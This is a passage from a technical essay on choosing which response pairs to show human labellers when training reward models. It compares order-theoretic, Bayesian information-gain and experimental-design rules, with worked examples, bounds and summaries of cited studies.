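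The bound relies on strong assumptions: the developer knows every item's position exactly, the positions have no special alignments, the labeller makes no mistakes, and the average weights every possible ranking equally. Some rankings take at least $n-1$ comparisons. No other item lies between two neighbours in a ranking, so the labeller must compare them directly unless the features settle their order. For some ideal points, the features settle none of the $n-1$ neighbouring pairs.

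Reward models usually have far more than ten features. For a single prompt this removes the benefit, since eight responses described by seven or more features can generally come in any of the 40,320 orders. Any benefit has to come from using the same features across prompts. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses each, unrelated rankings would amount to about 153,000 bits. The 280,000 pairs divide the space of possible weights into at most $(e \cdot 280{,}000/4{,}096)^{4{,}096}$ regions, or about 31,000 bits. This is a fivefold reduction, though only if the features stay fixed and some set of weights reproduces the labeller's preferences exactly. Developers usually adjust the features during training as well. (The criteria from experimental design depend on features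 in the same way.)

### When no pair splits the rankings evenly

Once features rule out some rankings, the remaining rankings may not be the full set of linear extensions of any partial order, so the 1/3–2/3 conjecture no longer applies.

Suppose a set of $n$ rankings contains one standard order and the $n-1$ orders made by swapping two neighbouring items in it. Comparing two neighbours separates the one ranking that swaps them from the other $n-1$. All $n$ rankings agree on every other pair, so the best comparison separates only $1/n of the set from the rest. With eight items, the set has only three bits of entropy, but confirming the standard order takes seven comparisons. Identifying the labeller's ranking takes 4.4 comparisons on average across the eight rankings.

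This set lacks the rankings that would have provided a fair split. The relations shared by all eight rankings form a partial order with 34 linear extensions. This order is a finite section of the infinite example behind the constant 0.2764. Across all 34 rankings, the best pair has a split of more than 1/3. Removing the 26 rankings with two or more swaps lowers the best split to 1/8.

Something similar can happen with very few features. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta considers $m$ points on a circle and a straight line that separates positive from negative points. One possible line leaves every point negative, and for each point, another line makes only that point positive. In labelling terms, each point is a prompt with two responses. One candidate reward function prefers the first response on every prompt, and each of $m$ others disagrees with it on a different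 single prompt. Weighted sums of the same three features can produce all of these candidates. If the first candidate is correct, confirming it takes all $m$ labels.

Such targets are a small minority in this example. Dasgupta shows that if all the ways of dividing the points with a line are equally likely, the average number of labels is only proportional to $\log m$. For some other sets of candidates, even the average is at least $m/8$, so choosing questions carefully saves at most a constant factor.

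### Guarantees for arbitrary sets of rankings

Fredman's 1976 bound for sorting partial orders also covers this situation. For any set $\Gamma$ of rankings of $n$ items, as *An Optimal Algorithm for Sorting Pattern-Avoiding Sequences* (2024) gives the theorem, some sequence of comparisons identifies the right one in at most

$$\log_2 |\Gamma| + 2n$$

steps. With 1,000 items in ten dimensions this is about 2,170 comparisons, against a minimum of about 8,500 for unrestricted rankings.

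The proof does not need a pair that splits the whole set evenly. *A note on average-case sorting*, by Moran and Yehudayoff, describes a version of the method that handles unequal probabilities. It inserts the items one at a time into a growing list. Each place in the list has some probability of being right for the new item, given the order of the items already there. The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are these probabilities, then runs a binary search on it. Finding a place with probability $p$ takes at most $2+\log_2(1/p)$ comparisons, so likelier places tend to take fewer. The average number of comparisons for one insertion is at most the entropy of these probabilities plus 2. Over all $n$ insertions, the entropies add up on average to the entropy $H$ of the whole distribution, so the average total is at most $H+2n$ comparisons.

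The number of comparisons needed has an unavoidable term proportional to $n$, the number of items. After $n-2$ comparisons, at least two groups of items still have no comparison linking them, so more than one ranking is possible if every ranking has some probability, however small. A distribution with an entropy of 2 bits can therefore require $n-1$ comparisons.

The order-theoretic rule itself has weaker guarantees on arbitrary sets. Computer scientists call it greedy because it makes the best immediate choice without looking further ahead. If all rankings in $\Gamma$ are equally likely, Dasgupta proves that the greedy rule needs on average at most $4\ln|\Gamma|$ times as many labels as the best possible strategy. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, improve the factor to

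$$\frac{6\log_2|\Gamma|}{\log_2 C},$$

where $C$ is the average number of labels under the best strategy. They also show that no analysis of the greedy rule can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

The greedy rule can do worse than the best strategy because it ignores how an answer affects the usefulness of later questions. Dasgupta describes rankings that fall into several clusters, each of which allows a quick binary search. The best strategy finds the right cluster first, even if this eliminates rankings slowly at the start. The greedy rule may instead choose a more even split that leaves rankings from several clusters still possible.

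These guarantees are too weak to be useful for realistic problem sizes. With 1,000 items in ten dimensions, $\log_2|\Gamma|$ is about 168 and $C$ is at least that large. The improved factor is then about 136, so the guarantee allows at least 23,000 comparisons. Binary insertion never needs more than 8,977, even though it ignores the features. The greedy rule probably does much better than its guarantee here, but the theorem is not a reason to prefer that rule to Fredman's method.

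The greedy rule can do worse when some candidates are much more likely than others. Dasgupta constructs a case with $2n+1$ candidates whose probabilities range from $1/2$ down to $1/2^{n+1}$. The best strategy needs fewer than three questions on average, while the greedy rule needs at least $n/2$.

Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, asks instead which structure makes near-even splits available. One of his conditions is that a chain of questions connects any two questions, and that neighbouring questions in the chain give different answers for at most $k$ candidates. (A candidate and its exact opposite count as one.) The other is a mixture of questions on which every candidate answers yes and no about equally often. The number $c^*$ measures how far the best mixture falls short, with 0 meaning perfect balance. The greedy rule then finishes within

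$$\left\lceil \frac{\log N}{\log(1/\lambda)} \right\rceil \text{ questions}, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{\frac{1+c^*}{2},\ \frac{k+1}{k+2}\right\},$$

for $N$ candidates. The argument is that the answers go from mostly yes at one end of the chain to mostly no at the other, and if each step changes only a few answers, some question along the way must divide the candidates almost evenly.

Pairs of responses always allow perfect balance, because reversing the order of the pair reverses the answer. So $c^*=0$, and the bound depends only on $k$. If the responses differ only in length, neighbouring halfway points have one ranking between them, so $k=1$. This gives $\lambda=2/3$ and a multiplier of 1.71, the same as a guaranteed split of 1/3. With one order and its adjacent swaps, nearly all the candidates give the same answer to any question, so somewhere in the chain almost all the answers must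 change at once. Then $k$ is at least $n-2$, which makes the bound useless. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (Mussmann, 2018) relaxes the condition. It allows neighbouring questions to disagree on many candidates, provided that for any subset of those candidates, some question can divide it.

Knowing $k$ for the features of an actual reward model would be useful. To estimate how good the available splits are, a developer could sample weights that fit the labels so far and check how evenly the best pair divides the sampled weights.

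### Counting, sampling and sorting without either

Counting linear extensions exactly is practical for the usual number of responses per prompt, even though Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that the problem is #P-complete. A program can list all 40,320 rankings of eight responses almost instantly, and Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) put the practical limit at about 40 items in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*.

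For longer lists, a program can estimate the splits by sampling rankings. It starts from any ranking that agrees with the labels, repeatedly picks two neighbours at random, and swaps them on a coin flip unless the labels fix their order. After enough steps, every ranking that agrees with the labels is about equally likely. A thousand independent samples estimate the split of every pair to within about three percentage points. This is accurate enough, since a pair with a true split of 0.47 removes only 0.003 bits less uncertainty than an even one.

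With shared features, sampling weights is easier than sampling rankings. Rankings that fit a larger region of weights then count for more. Dasgupta considers the equivalent calculation for linear classifiers feasible but inconvenient.

Another line of research avoids splits. It studies sorting under partial information, in which a program receives some existing comparisons and must finish the ranking with as few new ones as possible. Jeff Kahn and Jeong Han Kim gave the first polynomial-time method in 1992. *Sorting under Partial Information (without the Ellipsoid Algorithm)* (Cardinal et al., 2009) reports its original guarantee as $54.45\log_2 e(P)$ comparisons. The seven-label knockout tournament among eight responses leaves 315 rankings, so the guarantee would allow 452 more comparisons, even though eight responses form only 28 pairs.

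Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues (2024) gave a much simpler method in *Fast and Simple Sorting Using Partial Information*. It keeps a pool of responses that could come next in the ranking because the labels so far don't place any other unranked response above them. It finds the best response in the pool, moves it to the finished list, and adds any responses that could now come next. The pool is a heap, a data structure for finding the best item quickly, of a kind that needs few comparisons to remove a recently added item. With an extra step for stretches where the order is nearly complete, the method needs at most a constant times $\log_2 e(P)$ new comparisons, without ever estimating $e(P)$.

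The method can also stop after finding the best $k$ responses. Haeupler and colleagues give RLHF as a typical use of this, because human experts make the comparisons and often only the top of the ranking matters. A developer who wants only the best of eight responses needs seven comparisons.

Haeupler and colleagues' method already has the best possible total computing time, up to a constant factor. *Simpler Optimal Sorting from a Directed Acyclic Graph* (van der Hoog, Rotenberg and Rutschmann, 2024) reaches the same bounds with a form of insertion sort. *Sorting under Partial Information with Optimal Preprocessing Time via Unified Bound Heaps* (Rutschmann, 2026) separates the preparation done before any new comparison from the sorting that follows, and speeds up only the sorting. The preparation takes time proportional to the number of existing labels and the sorting takes time proportional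 to $\log e(P)$, both of which are the best possible up to a constant factor.

That constant matters more to someone buying labels than to someone writing a sorting program. A method that guarantees twice the minimum number of comparisons is optimal in this theory, but could double the labelling bill. Van der Hoog and Rutschmann (2024) also prove, in *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information*, that a program that looks up only a limited part of the existing partial order beforehand must request more comparisons later. When a label costs fifty cents and a lookup costs almost nothing, the program should read the whole order. Exact counting is the better choice for eight responses per prompt. The fast methods become attractive when a developer has hundreds of responses in one list and many old labels.

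### Questions sent in batches

The results above assume that each answer arrives before the next question is sent. Commercial labelling rarely works this way. In the contracts Lambert describes, labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks.

If labellers get all the questions for a prompt at once, only the full set of pairs guarantees a complete ranking. If the batch omits a pair and those two responses turn out to be adjacent in the ranking, no other comparison can settle their order. Using a single batch therefore eliminates the guaranteed reduction in labels, and nine responses again need all 36.

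Labelling in a few rounds achieves most of the reduction in labels that comes from asking one question at a time. For four responses, labellers compare A with B and C with D in the first week. In the second week, they compare the two winners, and also the two losers. In the third, they compare the two middle responses if their order is still unknown. This takes at most five labels and 4.67 on average, the same as asking one question at a time. For eight responses, a scheme published by Ken Batcher in 1968 takes six rounds and at most 19 comparisons, against 16 one at a time and 28 all at once. When the rankings for different prompts are unrelated, the answers for one don't affect the questions for another, so each weekly batch can include a round from all 10,000 prompts.

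Asking questions in batches is much less efficient when prompts share features, because each answer could have guided the questions about every other prompt. Suppose 1,000 responses differ only in length, and a labeller prefers those closer to one ideal length. If the midpoints between all pairs of lengths are different, there are 499,501 possible rankings.

| Number of batches | Comparisons needed in total |
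|---|---|
| 1 | 499,500 |
| 2 | 1,412 |
| 6 | 48 |
| 19 (one comparison each) | 19 |

To achieve these totals, each batch has to spread its questions evenly over the range still open. Filling a batch with the most evenly split pairs does badly because their halfway points are all near the middle. Ten such questions usually leave about half the rankings, while ten evenly spaced ones leave about one in eleven.

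Jamieson and Nowak show that when questions are chosen at random in advance, identifying the ranking requires almost all pairs. In ten dimensions, the region of ideal points that produces a given ranking has at least ten boundaries. Each boundary corresponds to a pair of items next to each other in the ranking, and only a label on that pair can rule out the ranking on the other side. A random selection must include about 93 percent of all pairs, or about 466,000 for 1,000 items, to have a 50 percent chance of containing ten particular pairs.

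This high number comes from requiring the exact ranking. A developer who accepts a model that gets 5 percent of pairs wrong needs far fewer labels. Dasgupta notes that, under standard learning theory, reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes very roughly $d/\varepsilon$ random labels, provided that some setting of the model fits the labeller perfectly. With ten features and an error rate of 5 percent, that is on the order of 200 labels, which the developer can send out in a single batch.

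## The Bayesian position: show the pair with the highest expected information

In the order-theoretic method, a ranking ruled out by one label stays ruled out, even if the label was a mistake. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over reward functions. Each label only shifts the probabilities, so one mistaken label has a limited effect.

### One round of the method

A developer starts with a prior, the probability distribution over reward functions before any labels arrive. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the prior might treat all sets of weights up to a certain size as equally likely. The developer also needs an answer model, usually Bradley–Terry, which gives the probability of each label under each reward function. When a label arrives, the developer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each reward function by the probability of that label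 under that function, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. A program uses the updated distribution, called the posterior, to score every candidate pair, and the labeller sees the pair with the highest score.

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, one scoring response A 3 points above response B and the other scoring it 3 points below. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller has a 95 percent chance of preferring A if the first function is correct and a 5 percent chance if the second is. If the labeller prefers A, the probability of the first function rises from 50 to 95 percent. If the gap were 0.2 points, it would rise only to 55 percent.

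The same procedure works directly on rankings. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (Sørensen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which a labeller has a true ranking and contradicts it at the same error rate $\varepsilon$ for every pair. For a single labeller, all rankings start out equally likely. Each label then multiplies the weight of the rankings it contradicts by $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, relative to the rankings that agree with it. If the labeller puts A above B and C above D among the four responses, and the error rate is 10 percent, the six rankings that agree with both labels have 81 percent of the probability. The other 18, which order theory would give no weight, share the remaining 19 percent.

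### The formula for information gain

The Bayesian score for a pair is its information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the distribution over all the reward model's parameters. Calculating this directly takes a lot of computation. For 280,000 candidate pairs, a program would have to carry out 560,000 trial updates, one for each possible answer to each pair, and measure the entropy after each update.

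Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by using a symmetry. A label gives exactly as much information about the reward function as the reward function gives about the label, and the label has only two possible values. Write $p_r$ for the probability that the labeller prefers A to B under reward function $r$, and $\mathbb{E}_r$ for an average over the posterior. Then

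$$\text{information gain} = h\big(\mathbb{E}_r[p_r]\big) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[h(p_r)\big], \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, which measures the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures labeller noise, the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew the reward function. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the reward function, which is the only part the label can reduce.

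In the example with gaps of 3 points, the average prediction is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit. Each reward function's own prediction has a low entropy of 0.28 bits, so the gain is 0.72 bits. To apply the formula to a large model, a program draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior, computes each one's prediction for every candidate pair, and averages. The program doesn't need to make any trial updates.

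### When the rule agrees with order theory

Suppose the labeller makes no mistakes and every linear extension of a partial order $P$ is equally likely. Each ranking then predicts the label on $x$ and $y$ with certainty. Every $p_r$ is 0 or 1, every $h(p_r)$ is zero, and the second term vanishes. The average prediction is the share of rankings that put $x$ above $y$, so

$$\text{information gain} = h\!\left(\frac{e(P+xy)}{e(P)}\right).$$

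The information gain is $h$ of the split. Since $h$ is symmetric around 1/2 and increases from 0 to 1/2, the pair with the most even split has the highest gain. The two rules therefore choose the same pair, apart from ties.

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, note that the equivalence also holds when some candidate rankings are more likely than others, as long as labels are noiseless. The even-split rule must then divide the total probability of the rankings evenly, instead of their number.

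The two rules also choose the same pair when labellers make errors at a fixed rate $\varepsilon$. If the less likely answer has a share $s$ of the posterior probability, its average predicted probability is $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)s$, which still rises with $s$. The second term is $h(\varepsilon)$ for every pair. These errors therefore make every label less informative but don't change which pair is best. The rules can choose different pairs when some pairs are noisier than others, as they are under Bradley–Terry.

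### Coin flips and firm disagreements

The table shows five pairs, each with a different set of plausible reward differences between its two responses.

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Average prediction that A wins | First term | Second term | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 under every reward function | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| +0.2 under half, −0.2 under half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
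| +3 under half, −3 under half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| +3 under three quarters, −3 under one quarter | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| +3 under every reward function | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

With the first pair, every reward function gives either label a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule then multiplies each one's probability by the same 0.5, so the posterior doesn't change. With the third pair, the reward functions make confident, opposing predictions, so one label makes half of them much less likely.

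The even-split rule does worst on the second pair. A and B are equally likely to be better, so the order-theoretic measure ranks no pair above it, but a label on it provides only about a hundredth of the information that a label on the third pair does. Even a label on the fourth pair, whose split is uneven, provides about 80 times as much information as one on the second. A developer who has to know which of two nearly equal responses is better will need many labels on that pair, but someone training a reward model can usually use them on other pairs.

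Using the first term alone doesn't solve this problem. Houlsby and colleagues describe an earlier method, maximum entropy sampling, that omits the second term. This is harmless if every answer is equally noisy. In classification, where noise varies, demonstrations show such methods repeatedly choosing questions whose answers are close to random.

### From volume removal to easy questions

In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed measuring an experiment by the information it provides, and in 1992 David MacKay applied the idea to choosing training data. Robotics researchers learning rewards from comparisons often used another measure, volume removal, which is closer to the order-theoretic rule.

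In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used this approach to learn how people want an autonomous car to drive. Their program generated pairs of driving trajectories and chose the pair whose answer was expected to remove the most volume from the space of possible rewards. They proved a bound on the number of questions needed, and their method converged faster than alternatives that did not choose or generate questions actively.

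With noisy answers, removing volume means lowering the weight of candidate reward functions that gave the answer a low probability. For two options, maximising the expected volume removed is the same as maximising $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Without noise, this is the expected share of candidates that the label eliminates. The formula has no term for noise, so it gives the first three pairs in the table the same top score.

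In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that the best possible question by this measure is a choice between two identical options. Volume removal had still worked well in practice, and they attribute this to the search getting stuck at local optima that happened to be more informative. They also show the problem with merely similar options, using the example of a robot that knows only that its owner's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. The robot would ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, because a correct answer would halve the range, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

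They recommended information gain instead, and interpreted its two terms as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's uncertainty when answering. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot is unsure of but the person is sure of. In all four simulated tasks, tested with 100 random reward functions, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal. Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal and slightly fewer than random questions.

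Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also compared the behaviour that resulted from each learned reward, and they preferred the behaviour from information gain. The tasks used short robot movements and a reward that was a weighted sum of a few features, so the results don't show how much easier the method would make comparing two long pieces of text.

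### What greedy selection guarantees

Information gain is a greedy rule too. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a condition under which greedy choice is close to optimal. Write $\Delta(q\mid\psi)$ for the expected benefit of question $q$ after the answers $\psi$. An objective is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(q\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(q\mid\psi') \quad\text{whenever } \psi' \text{ contains all the answers in } \psi \text{ and possibly more.}$$

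If a question's expected benefit is never negative and never rises as other answers come in, choosing $k$ questions greedily achieves on average at least $1-1/e$, or 63 percent, of what the best strategy achieves with $k$ questions.

For active learning, Golovin and Krause prove the condition for noiseless labels and one objective, the total probability of the candidates eliminated so far. If a label splits the remaining probability into parts $a$ and $b$, it eliminates $2ab/(a+b)$ on average. This average cannot rise when $a$ or $b$ shrinks, and further answers never increase either part.

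Information gain does not satisfy the condition. In the four-response example, a label on A and D initially gains 0.65 bits. If the labeller first compares A with C and prefers C, three rankings remain, and a label on A and D then gains 0.92 bits. The expected number of rankings it eliminates falls from 1.67 to 1.33, as the theorem requires. The difference has no practical effect when labels are noiseless, because both objectives choose the same pair, so any guarantee for one covers the other.

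The guarantees are weak. Eliminating 63 percent of the rankings provides only 1.44 bits of information, and ranking eight responses takes 15.3 bits. Golovin and Krause's bound on the number of labels needed to identify the right candidate is the best possible average multiplied by $(\ln(1/p_{\min})+1)^2$, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely candidate. For eight unranked responses, the multiplier is 135, although there are only 28 pairs to label. The bound is looser than Dasgupta's.

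A more practical guarantee applies to batches chosen before any answers arrive. A developer can build the batch one pair at a time, always adding the pair that contributes the most information beyond what the batch already provides. The result contains at least 63 percent as much information as the best batch of the same size, and a batch built this way but three times as large contains at least 95 percent as much as that best batch. The guarantee relies on the answers being independent given the reward function, in which case learning one answer cannot, on average, increase the gain from another pair. For example, averaged over both answers to A against C, the gain from A against D falls from 0.65 bits to 0.46. Bıyık and colleagues state the guarantee for questions asked one at a time, but the theorem they cite is about sets fixed in advance.

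The same distinction affects their rule for when to stop. They subtract each question's cost from its gain and stop when the best remaining question has a negative net value. Their proof assumes that later questions are fixed in advance, and the rule can stop too early when those questions depend on earlier answers. With the eight equally likely rankings from the previous section (one standard order and the seven orders with a single swap), the best first label gains 0.54 bits, so at a cost equivalent to 0.6 bits per label the rule would stop immediately. Continuing would gain 3 bits for an average of 4.4 labels, which cost the equivalent of about 2.6 bits.

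Greedy rules can also waste labels when the developer doesn't need the whole ranking. If only the best of the four responses matters, comparing A with C and comparing B with D each gain one bit about the ranking, but only the first identifies the best response. Golovin and colleagues describe a case with $n$ candidates where one question would be enough and the even-split rule may take $n/2$ on average. Measuring information only about the quantity of interest can also fail, because two questions may be decisive together even when neither is informative alone. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) shows that a greedy policy without adaptive submodularity can do arbitrarily badly in such cases.

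Golovin and colleagues propose an alternative, equivalence class edge cutting (EC²), which considers every combination of two candidate rankings that differ on what the developer wants to know. The example has nine such combinations, each with one ranking that puts A at the top and one that puts C there. A label separates a combination by eliminating at least one of its two rankings. Comparing A with C separates all nine, and comparing B with D separates seven, so the method chooses A and C. The EC² objective is adaptive submodular.

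### Approximating the posterior of a neural network

All of this assumes that the developer can sample reward functions from the posterior. Sampling is fairly easy when the reward function is a weighted sum of a few features, but not when it is a neural network. A Gaussian posterior over 8 billion parameters would need a covariance matrix with $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries.

The simplest substitute is an ensemble. The developer trains perhaps five copies of the reward model from different random starting points and treats them as five samples from the posterior. With dropout, the developer trains a single network and makes several predictions, switching off a random part of the network each time. A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained parameters, using the curvature of the likelihood to set its width in each direction.

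Last-layer methods treat most of the network as fixed. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 last-layer features for several 7-billion-parameter language models. With that many features, a covariance matrix for the last-layer weights has about 17 million entries, which is easily manageable. The disadvantage is that the posterior leaves out uncertainty about the features.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, September 2026) looks for a small number of directions across the whole network. The method first trains a network on eight labels, saving 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. From the snapshots, it extracts 200 directions in which the parameters varied, then allows the network to change only along those directions. The posterior is a Gaussian over 200 numbers. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects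 from noisy measurements, updates it after each label. The filter replaces the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line near the current estimate, so the posterior stays Gaussian and an explicit formula gives its new mean and covariance. Each update uses only the newest label, while the other methods in the study retrain on all the labels so far.

Zhou and Biyik compared five methods on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots and a robot hand. Each method could request 60 labels from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program generated the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, and roughly 5 to 15 percent of them favoured the worse option. They scored each method by how well its reward model predicted the labels on 3,000 test pairs over the course of training.

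| Method | Approximate posterior | Gain in score from choosing pairs by information gain instead of at random | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | One network with random parts switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace | Gaussian around the trained parameters | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | Samples of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
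| Subspace Kalman filter | Gaussian over 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |

With actively chosen pairs, the Kalman filter scored higher than the ensemble, dropout and Laplace, and about the same as last-layer sampling. It took 12 minutes per run, while last-layer sampling took 780. Choosing pairs actively improved the filter's score only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant. The differences imply that the filter with random pairs scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with actively chosen pairs. In this experiment, improving the approximation of the posterior helped more than improving the choice of pairs.

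On crowd-sourced labels from real people, none of the five methods predicted preferences well, and none did better with chosen pairs than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labellers had different preferences, which a Gaussian with a single peak can't represent. (Random choice has also matched active selection in trials with language models.)

The filter also gives too much weight to labels on near-ties, because it assumes that every label has a noise variance of 0.07. Under Bradley–Terry, the variance is 0.25 for an exact tie and close to zero for a clear winner. Zhou and Biyik found that some noise settings made the filter overfit after a few labels, while others kept it from learning much. Their main experiments used networks with only two hidden layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of a large language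 model.

### When the prior is wrong

The main objection to the Bayesian position is that the score is unreliable when the beliefs used to compute it are wrong. In the earlier example, two reward functions disagree by 3 points in each direction. If the prior gives the first a probability of 99 percent, the information gain of the pair falls from 0.72 bits to 0.04. If the second reward function is in fact the right one, two labels preferring B would raise its probability from 1 percent to about 80 percent. But the rule may never select this pair for labelling, because it ranks the pair below hundreds of others about which the posterior is less confident. Golovin and Krause describe robustness to incorrect priors as a source of open problems.

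One reply is to find out where the prior is unreliable and widen it there. In October 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu at MIT tested this in *Asking Smarter Questions* on robots that first learn from demonstrations and then ask questions. They observe that people can't attend to everything while demonstrating a task. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but give little thought to its distance from people. The robot may then wrongly conclude, with some confidence, that this distance doesn't matter, and have to use its early questions to correct the mistake.

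Merker and colleagues divide the features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is relevant to the task. They keep the posterior from the demonstrations for features the person taught well, make it flat for relevant features the person neglected, and concentrate it near zero for irrelevant ones. Most of the uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the same formula for information gain selects questions about them.

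In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected prior raised the reward of the robot's preferred trajectories by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with standard information gain. These figures are averages over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest improvement for any combination was 30.8 percent, after four questions. The corrected prior also did better than a method that kept the original posterior but chose questions about the neglected features.

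In a user study, twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The corrected prior significantly improved the learned reward, and so did explanations telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about. The two together helped more than expected from their separate effects. Participants found questions with an explanation easier, though they did not significantly prefer any of the four conditions. In the simulations, explanations sometimes became harmful after the first few questions, because answers about one feature alone don't show how to weigh it against the others.

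The user study is a favourable test, since the researchers told the robot which features were neglected and gave participants the goals of the task. When the simulated robot had to infer which features were neglected and misclassified a well-taught one, it discarded good information and started from a worse position. The method would also be difficult to apply to language. It lets a person be asked to focus on a named feature, such as the distance to a laptop, but most of the 4,096 features of a language model have no such names.

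A simpler precaution is to choose some of the pairs at random. These will sometimes include pairs that the developer would never select using a mistaken posterior, and they allow a fair test of its predictions. If labellers agree with only 80 percent of the predictions that the reward model makes with 95 percent confidence, the developer knows that the information-gain scores are unreliable too.

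### When the answer model is wrong

An inaccurate answer model causes a different error, because it affects what the program learns from each label as well as which label it requests. Under Bradley–Terry, a label on a pair with a gap of 3 points changes the odds between the two reward functions by a factor of 20. If labellers are only half as sensitive to reward differences as the model assumes, the correct factor is 4.5. The posterior then becomes confident too quickly, and the rule stops selecting pairs that are still uncertain.

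Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on an accurate model of how people answer. In an appendix, they show how to handle an unknown sensitivity parameter by giving it a probability distribution and averaging the information gain over that distribution. Sørensen and colleagues do something similar for rankings, using a prior on the error rate that allows any value below one half. Both approaches can correct a wrong parameter value but still rely on the answer model having the right formula.

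The formula may well be wrong for text. Under Bradley–Terry, a comparison is easy whenever the rewards are far apart, but a labeller may struggle to compare two long technical answers even if one is much better. The cost term in Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule can partly correct for this, because a developer can assign a higher cost to pairs that take longer to read or that differ in many ways. They tested a cost based on how the pairs differ, which favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature. Setting such costs for text would require data on how long labellers take and how often they contradict themselves on different kinds of pairs.

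## The statistical design position: show the pair that most reduces estimation error

Statisticians who design experiments use no prior, so they avoid the problem of a mistaken one. They assume that the labels depend on a single true set of reward weights, $\theta^*$. A developer estimates these weights by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary reward-model training, and chooses the pairs that should bring the estimate closest to $\theta^*$. This approach still needs a model of how labellers answer, nearly always Bradley–Terry, and is no better protected than the Bayesian approach if that model is wrong.

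### Fisher information

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. For a pair of responses, write $z$ for the difference between their features. The reward gap is then $z^\top\theta^*$, and the labeller prefers the first response with probability $p=\sigma(z^\top\theta^*)$. The Fisher information of $n$ labels is the matrix

$$I=\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top .$$

With enough labels, the errors in the estimated weights are approximately Gaussian with covariance matrix $I^{-1}$, so more information means smaller errors.

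The information each pair contributes is a product of two factors. The first is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the label's probability. It is 0.25 at a tie, about 0.105 at a reward gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. It is highest at a tie because the logistic curve is steepest there, so a small change in the weights changes $p$ most. The second factor grows with the square of the feature difference.

Take two features, accuracy and detail, each with a true weight of 1. The last column multiplies $p(1-p)$ by the squared length of $z$.

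| Response A compared with B | Difference in accuracy | Difference in detail | Reward gap | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, more detailed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| More accurate, equally detailed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| More accurate, less detailed | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Almost identical | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The best pair to show is two responses that differ greatly in features but little in reward. The last two pairs are both exactly tied in reward, but one is a hundred times as informative as the other because it makes the labeller trade accuracy against detail.

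The third pair can measure only that trade-off. If both weights were 2 instead of 1, its reward gap would still be zero, so its labels would look the same. Any set of exact ties can show how the features trade off, but not how large the weights are overall. Measuring their overall size requires pairs with a clear winner. If two responses differ by the same amount in accuracy and detail, a label is most informative at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92 percent of the time. At smaller gaps the features differ too little, and at larger gaps the label is too predictable.

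### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

The size of a matrix can be measured in several ways, so a developer needs a rule for comparing one set of pairs with another. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $I$, which gives the smallest confidence region. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of $z^\top I^{-1}z$ over the candidate pairs, which gives the smallest worst-case variance.

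Suppose a developer has 100 labels to divide between the trade-off pair, with feature differences of 2 and −2, and a second pair, with feature differences of 1 and 1. The second pair has a reward gap of 2. Labels on one pair give no information about the other's gap.

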